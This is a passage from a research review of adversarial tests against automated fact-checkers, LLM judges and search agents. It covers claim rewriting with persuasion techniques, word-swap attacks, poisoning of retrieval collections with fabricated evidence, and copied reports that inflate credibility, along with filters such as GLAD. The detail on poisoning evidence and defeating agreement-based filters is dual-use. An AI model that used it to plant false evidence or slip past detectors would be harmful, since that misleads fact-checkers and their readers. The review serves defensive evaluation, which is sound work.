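Some techniques also worked much better than others. Insults, guilt by association, changing the subject and emotionally loaded language got less than 5% of false claims past RoBERTa when it had the correct evidence. These include the techniques that people most readily recognise as propaganda. Vague wording succeeded for 38% of false FEVER claims, and repeating part of the claim for 25%. Slogans worked for 74% when RoBERTa had only the claim, but for 7% when it had the evidence.

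A real system also has to find that evidence. Leite and colleagues measured how much of the correct evidence appeared in the first five search results. On FEVER, rewriting claims with a randomly chosen persuasion technique reduced this share by 17 percentage points for BM25, which matches words, and by 8 for Contriever, which compares numerical representations of meaning. Vague wording reduced it by 53 and 42 points, respectively, because it removes the names and numbers that lead a search to the right page. Repetition had little effect because it kept all the original words. The accuracy figures above apply only when the search has already succeeded, so a complete system would probably do worse, especially on vague claims.

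The results are probably not peculiar to one model. Using Llama 3 instead of Qwen2.5 to rewrite the claims produced almost the same drop on FEVEROUS. A version of Llama 3 not trained on these collections fell from 89.3% to 77.1% on FEVER with random techniques, and to 15.3% with the worst ones. The study tested no defences, though it suggests that fuller evidence helps. Vague wording succeeded for 38% of false claims on FEVER but only 15% on FEVEROUS, where each claim comes with about twice as many pieces of evidence.

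### When a claim becomes too vague to be false

Vague wording succeeds, but a false claim that loses its concrete details may no longer be false. One FEVEROUS claim gave the incubation period of the Malaysian plover's eggs as 50 days, while the evidence gives about 30. The rewritten claim gave it as "approximately one and a half months", which is still wrong, so the fact-checker was mistaken in accepting it.

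Another claim was that the ending of *Hannah and Her Sisters* has nothing to do with Thanksgiving, although the film ends with a Thanksgiving dinner. In the rewritten claim, the ending has "a nuanced disconnect from the holiday season". It is hard to say what would make this true or false. A careful person might answer "not enough information", and answering "true" is wrong mainly because it treats the sentence as a definite claim.

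A third example appears to be mislabelled. FEVER marks as false the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record, but the evidence describes it as her fourth studio album and third major-label record, which supports the claim. The fact-checker changed its answer from "false" to "true" after the claim was restated as something true fans must recognise. The study lists this as a successful deception, although the new answer seems to be correct.

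Such cases are too rare to explain the average results. When annotators checked 30 claims with vague wording against the evidence, 28 kept their label and two had become too vague to judge. Even if every claim of that kind fooled the fact-checker, those claims would account for only a small part of the 38% success rate on FEVER.

The worst-version results are much less certain. Across all 15 techniques, about 10% of the checked rewrites no longer fit their original label, mostly because they had become too vague. If these errors were independent, about 79% of claims would have at least one invalid version among the 15. The attacker's search could often pick an invalid version, and nobody checked the selected versions separately. The 76% success rate for false claims is therefore an upper limit on the rate of genuine detector failures.

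How strictly to screen rewrites depends on the purpose of the test. Cen and colleagues' program, which requires a rewrite to keep every date and quantity, would probably reject the plover and Thanksgiving rewrites. That is reasonable for measuring whether a fact-checker can still refute the original claim. But a platform also has to deal with vague statements that leave readers with a false impression. Leite and colleagues cite earlier work in which human fact-checkers often disagreed about vague claims, so there may be no correct label to train a detector on. It is safer to let the system answer that a claim is too vague to check, and to count any "true" verdict on such a claim as an error.

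### Small edits and how many tries they take

Earlier tests mostly replaced words or characters instead of rewriting whole passages. With BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues compared eight such methods against four text classifiers. The table gives the method that changed the most verdicts in each task, averaged over the classifiers:

| Task | Verdicts changed | Average tries per text |
|---|---|---|
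| Strongly partisan news | 90% | 910 |
| Propaganda in single sentences | 84% | 887 |
| Fact-checking | 83% | 153 |
| Rumours on Twitter | 62% | 860 |

These figures count a change in either direction, and some of the altered texts had a different meaning. But they show that a single change can matter a great deal. One classifier labeled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 95% confidence. Replacing "Despite" with "Given" reversed the label, and the attack took 26 tries to find that change.

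A news article gives an attacker many places to make a change, and altering one minor sentence usually leaves the article's message intact. But searching a long text takes many more tries. The BERT-ATTACK method changed 72% of verdicts on propaganda sentences with 76 tries, while on partisan news it needed 910 (see table). Rumours were the hardest to disguise, perhaps because each discussion contains many posts that give some indication of how credible the story is.

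A platform that limits the number of tries should therefore make these attacks less successful. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) tested methods that averaged between 18 and 44 tries per text. The method that altered the texts more heavily still changed 29% to 79% of a small neural network's verdicts, depending on the task, and 22% to 73% of the verdicts of Gemma 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters.

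Some of that success came from changing the texts' meaning. In the task where the heavier method changed 75% of the small network's classifications, the altered texts had an average semantic score of 0.56 on BODEGA's scale from 0 to 1. A gentler method raised the score to 0.75 but changed only 55% of the classifications. The average attack by either method needed no more than 50 tries, so a limit that low would reduce the danger without removing it.

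### Larger and newer detectors

Tests so far give only limited support for the idea that better language models will solve the problem. In BODEGA's fact-checking task, Gemma 7B was more accurate than BERT, an older and much smaller model (F1 of 0.97 versus 0.94). Yet the best attack aimed at making false claims pass did better against Gemma (BODEGA score of 0.52) than against BERT (0.41). BERT was the most robust of the three pretrained models on three of the four tasks. Smaller models weren't always more robust, however, since the smallest network in the study, which had no pretraining, was the easiest to fool. Przybyła and colleagues don't know why robustness didn't improve with accuracy.

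Model size also made little difference in the persuasion tests. Random persuasion techniques reduced accuracy by an average of 13.6 points for RoBERTa and 13.3 for both Llama 3 and Mistral.

All of these models are small or old by current standards. The newest detectors in the restyling and persuasion studies use open models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the only proprietary ones are GPT-3.5 and its relative InstructGPT. None of the studies tested a leading commercial model from 2025 or 2026, a model that reasons step by step before answering, or a search agent. Such systems have more factual knowledge stored and can look up more, so they may detect a falsehood whatever its style. But the models that rewrote the text were also small or old, and Leite and colleagues expect that stronger ones might make some of the weaker persuasion techniques more effective.

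Wu et al. and Tahmasebi et al. have published their data, so anyone can run the restyling tests on a current model. A large drop in detection performance from the original articles to the rewritten ones would be a clear warning that restyling can fool the model. A small drop might only mean that these old stories were in the model's training data.

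## Testing with fabricated evidence

A fact-checker that had the correct evidence rejected most false claims, even after the claims had been rewritten once. A deceiver may therefore do better to leave the claim alone and change what the fact-checker reads. Researchers use the term evidence poisoning for placing false documents in the collection that the fact-checker searches. In published tests, one or two false sentences per claim changed many verdicts, most easily when no genuine document contradicted the claim. Filters can remove most false sentences when those sentences are a minority of the search results, but a filter that relies on agreement among documents fails once false sentences are the majority.

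A false document misleads the fact-checker only if the search returns it and the model then bases its verdict on it. If the search returns it for 80% of the relevant claims, and the model relies on it in 60% of those cases, it misleads the fact-checker on 48% of the claims. A defender can try to lower either rate, but the same features of a document tend to raise both. A fabricated notice headed "Inspectors find lead in Eastmere's drinking water" shares nearly all its important words with the claim it supports, so a search ranks it near the top. The model then receives a passage that states the claim almost word for word. The water utility's genuine notice shares few of those words and may not appear in the results.

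Fabricated evidence has already fooled chatbots outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a television investigation from March 2026 whose makers invented a fitness tracker, the "Apollo-9", and published fake expert reviews and rankings of it. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. Sources with editors are vulnerable too. *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Du, Bosselut and Manning, 2022) reports that the Croatian Wikipedia carried nationalist bias for at least ten years.

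### Claims that nothing contradicts

Du and colleagues also ran an early large test of evidence poisoning. They had the language model Grover write ten articles for each FEVER claim and added these to the Wikipedia text that three fact-checkers searched. They used only claims labelled "refuted" or "not enough information", so a verdict of "supported" was always wrong. The table gives the accuracy for each kind of claim, in per cent, before and after the addition:

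| Fact-checker | Refuted claims | Claims without enough information |
|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 74.0 → 39.6 | 72.1 → 17.5 |
| KGAT | 72.5 → 42.5 | 69.0 → 15.6 |
| MLA | 78.7 → 71.8 | 73.1 → 31.9 |

Both kinds of claim received about the same share of false evidence, but performance fell far more on the claims without enough information. Du and colleagues attribute this to missing counter-evidence. Wikipedia has at least one sentence that contradicts each refuted claim, but nothing to counter the false articles about the others. Topics with little reliable material are known as data voids. Knowledge stored in the model probably explains part of the gap, because CorefBERT still scored 27% on refuted claims and 15% on the others when the false articles were the only evidence available.

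A single false sentence caused most of the drop in accuracy. CorefBERT's overall accuracy fell from 73% to 35% when the researchers let only one false sentence reach the verdict model, and to 29% when they set no limit. Replacing the false sentences with random ones from Wikipedia lowered accuracy by only about 7 points, so the fact-checkers were responding to what the sentences claimed and not just to the loss of useful evidence.

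The false documents didn't have to resemble the genuine ones. In a test on scientific claims, the genuine evidence was abstracts of research papers, while Grover imitated a medical news website. The search still returned Grover's text, and one system's score for labelling claims using abstracts fell from 51 to 26.

Du and colleagues also tried adding 74 million real news articles on the same subjects, and accuracy fell by only about 3 points. They take this to suggest that synthetic disinformation is more effective than false content written by people. But those news articles were not written to support the claims, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of tailoring a document to a particular claim. Sentences from the news articles reached the verdict model far less often than Grover's (17% against 65%).

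The test favored the attacker in some ways. Grover received the exact wording of each claim, and for about a fifth of the claims it copied that wording into its article. The researchers also assumed the search would find a false article if its title named the right subject.

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, removed some of these advantages. They planted only two sentences per claim in KGAT's collection, and the sentences worked about as well when the claims were reworded afterwards. KGAT's accuracy on refuted claims fell from 71.2% to 51.2% when the false evidence was added beside the genuine evidence, and to 49.2% when it replaced the genuine evidence, so keeping the genuine evidence gave little protection. Planting a single sentence, chosen as the most convincing of many candidates, cut accuracy to 44%.

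They think this happens because KGAT looks for any sentence that agrees with the claim and gives little weight to those that disagree. A test on 150 correct claims supports this. One claim was that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*. The researchers planted three sentences that named Columbia Pictures instead, and the search returned all three along with the genuine sentence. KGAT still labelled the claim "supported", with a probability of 0.86. The label was correct, but KGAT seems to have reached it by ignoring most of the evidence. The same behaviour would lead it to accept a false claim supported by a single false sentence.

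A deceiver can also hide genuine evidence. Abdelnabi and Fritz did this by replacing characters in the evidence with lookalikes, which lowered KGAT's accuracy on supported claims from 89.0% to 39.7%. Most of these claims moved to "not enough information". When an unaltered copy of the evidence remained in the collection, accuracy was 88.3%. Keeping a second copy therefore protects almost completely against this kind of hiding, but does very little against planted evidence.

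The three sentences about the 1997 film *Soul Food* gave three different release dates, in 2004, 2009 and 2012. Abdelnabi and Fritz therefore suggest that a fact-checker should also extract and check the side details in its evidence. They didn't test this, and GPT-2 wrote the sentences. A current model would probably contradict itself less often.

### Contaminating a few per cent of a collection

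*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) used two datasets, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, whose evidence comes from raw web reports. These reports are less tidy than Wikipedia and closer to what a working fact-checker has to search. A language model wrote five false sentences for each training claim, 58,385 in total, each supporting a wrong verdict. The false sentences made up 3.1% of the RAWFC collection and 7.4% of LIAR-RAW.

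The fact-checker in this test turns every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It retrieves the sentences whose embeddings are closest to the claim's, and a DeBERTa classifier then gives the verdict. The researchers tried two embedding models and retrieved three, five or ten sentences per claim, which makes twelve combinations across the two collections. They measured the damage as a relative loss:

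relative loss = (F1 with clean evidence − F1 with contaminated evidence) / F1 with clean evidence.

| | RAWFC | LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| False share of the collection | 3.1% | 7.4% |
| False share of the retrieved sentences | 6.8–17.4% | 16.7–35.2% |
| Relative loss of F1 | 1.1–15.2% | 11.9–46.9% |

False sentences that make up a few per cent of the collection can take up a third of the retrieved places because they aren't spread at random. RAWFC has about 154 genuine sentences for each training claim and LIAR-RAW about 62, and in both cases five false sentences target the same claim. Their share of the whole collection is therefore a poor guide to the danger. If somebody adds five false sentences about Eastmere to a collection of ten million, their share is close to zero, but a search for Eastmere might return all five.

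The largest loss, 46.9%, was on a task with six labels, where F1 fell from 0.280 to 0.148. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if the labels were equally common. The fact-checker was already weak, and the contamination left it no better than guessing. On RAWFC, which has three labels, F1 started at 0.52 to 0.62 and never fell by more than 15.2%. Qazi and colleagues think that six labels make an attack easier because it only has to shift the verdict to a neighbouring label.

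All twelve results come from a single random seed, and the researchers ask readers to treat them as rough magnitudes. Their later experiments used five seeds. On LIAR-RAW the average loss was again about half (48% and 50% for the two embedding models), so that result seems reliable. On RAWFC it was about 7%, roughly the size of the variation between seeds.

The most important limit is that Qazi and colleagues contaminated only the evidence that the classifier saw during training, then tested it on new claims with clean evidence. The classifier presumably learned to use evidence badly because it trained on examples in which the evidence contradicted the label. That is a realistic danger for anyone who trains a fact-checker on web data. But unlike the two earlier studies, the experiment doesn't measure what happens when a properly trained fact-checker retrieves a false sentence while checking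 a claim.

### Filters that look for odd text

Many early attacks on search systems used strings of words that a program had chosen only to rank highly. Such strings are often gibberish, which makes them easy to filter out. A common filter measures perplexity, a score for how poorly a language model predicts a text. Other filters group the retrieved passages by vocabulary or meaning and remove a group that looks unusual.

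A false sentence from a modern language model is grammatical, stays on topic and uses the vocabulary of news reports, so it has none of these oddities, and being false doesn't affect its perplexity. The filter RAGDefender reportedly detected 94% of the older kind of attack, but it caught between 27% and 38% of the sentences in Qazi and colleagues' test. In one of the four comparisons, it also removed so much genuine evidence that F1 was slightly lower with the filter (0.507) than without it (0.519).

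### How GLAD scores the retrieved sentences

Qazi and colleagues built their own filter, GLAD (Geometric-Lexical Adversarial Defense), which screens for disagreement between sentences rather than odd writing. They assume that genuine sentences about a claim resemble one another, while a false one must resemble the claim but contradict the rest of the evidence. The search returns 20 sentences, GLAD gives each a suspicion score, and the ten with the lowest scores go to the classifier.

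The score has two parts. For the geometric part, GLAD takes the average similarity between a sentence's embedding v_i and those of the other k − 1 retrieved sentences, and subtracts it from 1:

S_geo(i) = 1 − (1 / (k − 1)) × the sum over all j ≠ i of cos(v_i, v_j).

The cosine, cos, is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and lower for those that differ.

For the lexical part, GLAD represents each sentence by its words and two-word phrases, with more weight for rare ones, and sorts the sentences into three clusters. It treats the largest cluster as genuine and computes

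S_lex(i) = 0.6 × (distance from the centre of the largest cluster) + 0.4 × (1 − size of the sentence's own cluster / k).

A sentence is suspicious if its vocabulary is far from that of the largest cluster, or if few other sentences share its cluster. GLAD rescales both measures so that the lowest value among the retrieved sentences becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then averages them.

Suppose a search about Eastmere returns five sentences and GLAD has to keep three. The similarities behind these figures are invented:

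| Sentence from | Average similarity to the others | S_geo | S_lex | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' report | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Utility's notice | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Local reporter's article | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| False notice | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| False article | 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The false notice is alone in its cluster, at a distance of 0.6 from the centre of the largest cluster, so its S_lex is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.68. After rescaling, its geometric part is (0.500 − 0.425) / 0.150 = 0.50 and its lexical part is (0.68 − 0.28) / 0.46 = 0.87. The average of the two is 0.68. GLAD removes both false items. The geometric part alone would have removed the local reporter's article and kept the false notice.

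The next table compares the filters over five seeds. TrustRAG is an existing filter that splits the embeddings into two groups and drops the smaller one. Recovery is the share of the lost F1 that a filter wins back:

recovery = (F1 with filter − contaminated F1) / (clean F1 − contaminated F1).

| Filter | False sentences caught | Recovery on LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| RAGDefender | 27–38% | 3–8% |
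| TrustRAG | 54–72% | 47–70% |
| GLAD's geometric part alone | 57–78% | 45–54% |
| GLAD's lexical part alone | 17–27% | 4–14% |
| GLAD | 70–86% | 73–80% |

With one of the embedding models, for example, F1 on LIAR-RAW was 0.266 with clean evidence, 0.133 with contaminated evidence and 0.239 with GLAD, which recovered about 80% of the loss. On RAWFC, contamination lowered scores so little that recovery is hard to interpret. One of GLAD's two recovery figures on that dataset is 139%, which reflects chance variation, not a benefit from being attacked.

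GLAD always discards ten of 20 sentences. Discarding ten at random would catch half of the false ones on average, which makes GLAD's detection rates look less impressive. The lexical part alone caught far fewer than half because it mostly removed genuine evidence, but adding it to the geometric part raised detection by 8 to 14 points.

On clean collections, GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012, less than the variation between seeds, so an operator could leave the filter on all the time. But one language model wrote every false sentence, and no attacker in the test knew about GLAD. Qazi and colleagues say that an attacker who did could match the vocabulary of the genuine evidence, and they call testing this the most pressing next step. Because the evidence for the test claims was clean, the study also doesn't show how well GLAD protects a fact-checker that retrieves false sentences during use.

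### When false documents outnumber true ones

GLAD's formulas contain no measure of whether a document is true. If the first three rows of the Eastmere table were false and the last two genuine, with the same similarities, the scores would not change, and GLAD would remove the only genuine evidence. The same applies to any filter that judges documents only by how well they agree with one another. Such a filter can find the minority, but we need other information to tell whether the minority is wrong.

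GLAD keeps ten of the 20 retrieved sentences, so if 14 are false, at least four of those it keeps will be false even if it ranks them perfectly. False sentences took up an average of 35% of the retrieved places in the worst LIAR-RAW case, and for some claims the share was probably above half. Claims in a data void are the most exposed, since four false sentences are a majority if the search finds only three genuine ones about an obscure town.

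Filtering by agreement can also remove true evidence when nobody is attacking. Suppose inspectors really do find lead in Eastmere's water and publish a notice. The search returns that notice and 19 older pages that describe the water as clean. The notice is an outlier, so it may be among the ten sentences that GLAD discards. GLAD's good average on clean collections doesn't rule this out, because such cases would be rare in them. A fact-checker for current news should therefore consider the dates of its documents before it compares them.

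The missing information has to come from outside the text. Abdelnabi and Fritz recommend telling the fact-checker where each document comes from and drawing on several independent sources, as journalists do.

*ReliableRAG* (2026) evaluates individual facts instead of whole documents. It extracts short factual statements from the retrieved text and builds its answer from those it accepts, including correct statements from documents with low credibility. As the share of deceptive documents rose, its accuracy stayed nearly level, while the accuracy of two comparison methods, CrAM and Exclusion, fell substantially. The tests involved answering questions rather than checking claims.

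### Search agents

False evidence can mislead search agents, even though they can keep looking for a source that settles the matter. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that generic false evidence reversed 57.4% of verdicts for a system that checked each claim whole, and 42.4% and 45.3% for two agents that split claims into sub-questions. Tailoring the evidence to the sub-questions raised the agents' figures to 63.6% and 59.9%. The detailed justifications that the agents gave with their verdicts also helped the attacker, by up to 12.4 points when there were few false documents.

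Readers need the justifications to judge whether a verdict is sound, and outside testers need them to find mistakes. But when a justification names the decisive evidence, deceivers can see what to contradict. Hiding the justifications would hurt honest users most, and deceivers could still learn from the verdicts. A more sensible compromise is to publish the justifications, limit repeated queries, and watch for new documents that appear soon after a verdict and contradict the exact point it rested on. No study here has tested this compromise.

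Agents that are free to search often don't search well. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) builds small artificial internets in which researchers control what the agents find. A single plausible false page at the top of the search results caused a large drop in performance, even though the agents could also reach correct pages. The experiment put the false page only in the top position, so it doesn't show how much harm the same page would do further down.

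Bi and colleagues looked at where the process breaks down. They gave ten agents 120 shopping questions and a collection of 72,039 real web pages, to which they added 770 false pages that promoted invented brands. The false claim stayed the same, but its presentation became more realistic in three steps, from a bare assertion, through a passage in a normal-looking guide or review, to a page with apparent ratings, certificates and reports. The researchers then recorded whether an agent

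- saw the invented brand,
- treated it as a candidate,
- looked for independent evidence about it,
- recommended it in the final answer, or
- dropped it after checking.

Agents became worse at recognising false evidence as the pages became more realistic. Agents that searched for and opened pages themselves made fewer bad recommendations than agents given all the material at once, but they weren't consistently better at recognising false evidence. Agents told to be cautious checked more often, but checking rarely made an agent drop an invented brand it had already accepted. Frequent searching therefore doesn't prove that an agent would have changed its mind. These tests involved product recommendations, and an agent that must return "supported" or "refuted" might behave differently.

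Telling an agent to be suspicious can also make it too suspicious. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) tested agents that draw on a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, to which the researchers had added false entries. After an agent's first answer, they challenged it with a devil's advocate prompt that named the kind of attack. Detection rates rose from 43% to 100% for GPT-5-mini and from 27% to 100% for Google's Gemini, in 30 trials each. But the paper calls the defence "operationally useless" because it can't tell poisoned data from legitimate data. Since an agent that flags everything will catch every attack, a tester should also run any such prompt on clean evidence and report the false alarms alongside the detection rate.

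Retrieving more sources helps a system reject false evidence, if good sources exist. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) studied agents that do computer security work and may read false technical write-ups. The agents were more likely to reject a single false write-up when they retrieved several sources and could compare it with independent evidence. This worked much less well when no authoritative source contradicted the falsehood, the same weakness that Du and colleagues found in much simpler systems. Without such a source, a system has to either act on evidence that may be false or put off the decision, which for a fact-checker means answering "not enough information".

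Removing every false document still wouldn't make an agent reliable. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added only true documents, each answering a question similar to the one given to the agent. Across 12 combinations of model and test collection, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. The equivalent for Eastmere would be a genuine report of lead in a different town's water, or in Eastmere's water 30 years ago. A filter for false text should keep such a report, so the agent has to detect that it concerns another place or time.

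### Testing a particular system

Anyone evaluating a fact-checker or search agent should measure how quickly it gets worse as false evidence accumulates, because it can do well at one level of contamination and suddenly collapse at the next. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for this, with human-verified labels for claims from politics, entertainment, science, health, history and everyday life. For each claim, testers can raise the share of false documents step by step while keeping the claim and its correct label the same. Some of the false documents are genuine reports with only a name, number or date changed, so they are a good test of whether a filter relies on style. The benchmark also records which documents share a source.

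*DeepStress* (2026) separates the effects of a document's appearance and content on search agents by generating documents that vary in whether they look trustworthy, are factually correct, and are relevant. An agent that follows true and false documents equally often isn't checking whether they are true.

As with rewritten claims, the tester should report results for the retrieval and verdict steps separately. Suppose false documents mislead a fact-checker on 20 of 100 claims, but its search returned those documents for only 25. The overall failure rate is 20%, but the rate is 80% among claims where the fact-checker saw a false document. The fact-checker depends almost entirely on its search engine to keep false documents out, and a deceiver who got them ranked higher could push the overall rate towards 80%. For much the same reason, Bi and colleagues calculate their main results only for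 cases in which the agent saw the false claim.

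## Testing with many copies of one false report

A deceiver can publish one false report on many websites instead of writing several different ones. A detector that counts each website as a separate confirmation will rate the false claim as more credible the more often it appears. In one set of tests, two LLM judges mostly rejected claims after seeing a single report but accepted them after seeing three copies. Showing the judge only one report from each group of copies prevents much of this effect, but it doesn't help when outlets agree on a lie without copying one another.

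### Why copies add no evidence

Suppose a detector initially gives the Eastmere lead story a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. A news site then publishes a report that is three times as likely to appear if the story is true as if it is false. This raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Two more sites publish the same report. If all three sites gathered their information separately, the detector should multiply the original odds by 3 for each report, giving 27 to 9, or 75%. If the second and third sites copied the first, the probability should stay at 25%.

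The difference comes from the likelihood ratio of each later report, which has to take the earlier ones into account:

ratio for the second report = P(second report | first report, story true) / P(second report | first report, story false).

A site that reprints everything the first site publishes will carry the story whether or not it is true, so the ratio of those two probabilities is 1 and the copy adds no evidence. A copy can add a little evidence if an editor checks the story first. An editor who would reprint 90% of true stories and 60% of false ones gives a ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability that the story is true from 25% to 33%.

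A detector can also make the opposite mistake and treat three separate reports as copies, which leaves a story at 25% when it should be at 75%. Even separate reports can share an error, for instance if three reporters consult the same faulty register.

### How often news outlets copy each other

Honest outlets copy too, so copying isn't a sign of deception. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies. The paper's program splits the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping five-word phrases. It calculates the Jaccard similarity of two articles, which is the number of different phrases they share divided by the number of different phrases that appear in either. It links articles from different outlets if their similarity is at least about 0.6, and joins linked articles into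 chains.

The program linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and many articles' copies were missing from it. Of 150 linked pairs the researchers labelled, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, and 22 were syndicated. Another 27 were mistakes, where the program had matched standard text such as login pages. Removing such text before matching raised the share of correct links from 82% to 97%, while the share of articles linked stayed at 18.9%.

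### How four LLM judges responded to copies

Metales and colleagues then tested whether LLM judges count copies as confirmations. They used statements about invented people, such as the birthplace of one "Ta Tasken", and attributed the reports to invented outlets. The judges therefore couldn't draw on stored knowledge or on an outlet's reputation. In some conditions, a note explained that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The table gives the share of 80 lies that each judge accepted as true:

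| Judge | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies and the note | Ten copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% | 51% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% | 0% |

Three copies had a large effect on the two smaller models. Llama 3.2 changed its answer from false to true for 52 of the 80 lies and never from true to false. Gemini 2.5 Flash already answered "true" for 93% of the lies after one report, so copies could raise that rate by at most 7 percentage points. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance.

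A judge that used the note correctly would accept as many lies as it did after one report. None of the four did this. The note barely changed the verdicts of Llama 3.2 and phi4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every lie, even though it had accepted 64% of them after one report. Gemini also rejected every true claim about an invented person. The note seems to have worked as a general warning, so a deceiver who attached one to genuine news might get that news rejected.

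Other versions of the test suggest that the judges were persuaded by different outlet names and varied wording, both of which a deceiver can easily supply. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded more to wording, and accepted all 80 lies when the three reports phrased the claim differently. A note that wrongly described the copies as independent didn't significantly raise any judge's acceptance.

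Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer lies with ten copies than with three, which is harder to explain. The researchers counted phi4's answers that ran past the length limit as rejections, but leaving those out only raises its acceptance rate from 50% to 61%. Very large numbers of copies don't reliably make a judge accept fewer lies, since neither Gemini model showed this drop.

These results come from a preprint, and each percentage is uncertain by up to about 11 points. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and the two smaller ones ran in compressed versions, so the figures do not estimate how current commercial judges would perform. Schuster and colleagues found the same weakness in other models. In their tests with invented sources, repeating information from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for a government agency or newspaper. Further training reduced this repetition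 bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences, but only someone who can retrain the model can use this remedy.

### When a judge has no way to tell truth from lies

The judges accepted lies and true claims about invented people at about the same rate. They knew nothing about these people, and the true and false reports looked alike, so even a cleverer judge could not have told them apart. The judges' mistake was becoming much more confident after seeing copies that gave them no new evidence.

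A model's stored knowledge gives partial protection against false reports, but it also makes the model resist true claims that are unfamiliar. When Metales and colleagues tested phi4 on lies that contradicted well-known facts, it accepted 7% without any report and 24% with three copies of one. It accepted accurate news that a known fact had changed about as rarely, at 5% without a report and 20% with three copies.

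A judge that can only answer "true" or "false" has no good answer to a single unconfirmed report, so the researchers repeated part of the test with "unsure" as a third option. After one report, phi4 sensibly answered "unsure" for 68% of the lies and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 89%. After three copies, these figures fell to 4% and 41%, and all the other answers were "true". Forcing the judge to choose therefore does not explain the effect of copies. When given the note about a shared source, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unsure" every time instead of rejecting the claims.

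Anyone testing a detector can use the same comparison. It needs true and false claims about unfamiliar subjects, an "unsure" option, and three versions of the evidence: one report, several copies of that report, and several independently researched reports. A sound detector should give nearly the same verdicts whether it sees one report or several copies of it, and be more confident when it sees the independent reports.

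### Showing the judge one report from each chain

Since two judges ignored the note, Metales and colleagues tried removing the copies instead. Their program groups reports into chains and shows the judge only the earliest report from each chain. They tested this in a simulation where the judge reads a stream of news and decides which claims another model should learn. Each stream had 500 true claims and 171 lies, and each lie arrived as one report and ten copies.

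Removing copies lowered the share of lies accepted for all four judges, from 57% to 33% for phi4, 56% to 35% for Llama 3.2, 63% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of true claims accepted fell by no more than 4.2 percentage points. Flash improved least because it tends to accept the first report it is given.

Counting reports without the judge worked badly. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every copied lie but just a quarter of the true claims, many of which had only one or two reports. Requiring two separate chains let in 57% of the lies and half of the true claims. Lies passed this second rule because the program fails to recognise 8% of lightly edited copies, and each one it misses looks like a new source. If it misses copies independently, the chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92^10, or 57%. With 50 copies,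 the chance would be about 98%, so a deceiver could defeat this rule by publishing more copies.

### Copies in different words

Three language models each reworded 200 articles. The program linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals, because the rewrites shared almost no five-word phrases with the originals.

Names, dates and numbers usually survive rewording, while a reporter who investigates separately tends to add new ones. The researchers' second test therefore measures how many of these items are new:

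novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later report.

The items also include quotations, though these did not help. A later report counts as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. If a reworded version of the Eastmere article has ten items and eight are in the original, its novelty is 0.2 and it joins the original's chain. A second reporter's article with six new items out of ten has a novelty of 0.6 and counts as a separate report.

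This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught 74% when the rewriting model was prompted to invent extra details. But it caught just 17% of journalists' own rewrites of press releases and agency stories, because journalists usually add new names and figures.

The researchers then inserted their claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both tests on them. The table gives the share of claims that each judge accepted, first with all reports and then with one per chain:

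| Claims | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in near-identical copies | 57% → 9% | 56% → 7% |
| Lies in reworded copies | 67% → 14% | 62% → 9% |
| Lies in reworded copies with invented details | 67% → 34% | 62% → 25% |
| Lies from two colluding outlets | 62% → 61% | 30% → 30% |
| True claims | 51% → 49% | 34% → 24% |

The first row overstates how well the method works, because the same program found the chains of copies used in the test. The results for reworded copies don't have this problem, though they rest on only 20 original articles. They are also better than the simulation suggested, mainly because the program tended to miss several rewrites of one article and few rewrites of the others. Throughout, the judge read only the sentence in each article that contained the claim.

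After copies were removed, the share of true claims that Llama 3.2 accepted fell by 10 percentage points, a loss of nearly a third. It had accepted those claims, like the false ones, because they appeared several times. phi4's share fell only a little, but it still rejected half of all true claims, so removing copies isn't enough to make a model accurate.

The novelty test also can't distinguish a report that repeats a claim from one that denies it. If Eastmere's water utility denies the lead story using the same names and dates, the test may mark the denial as a copy. The judge would then see only the earlier, false report. A system that uses this test should check for contradictions before it discards anything.

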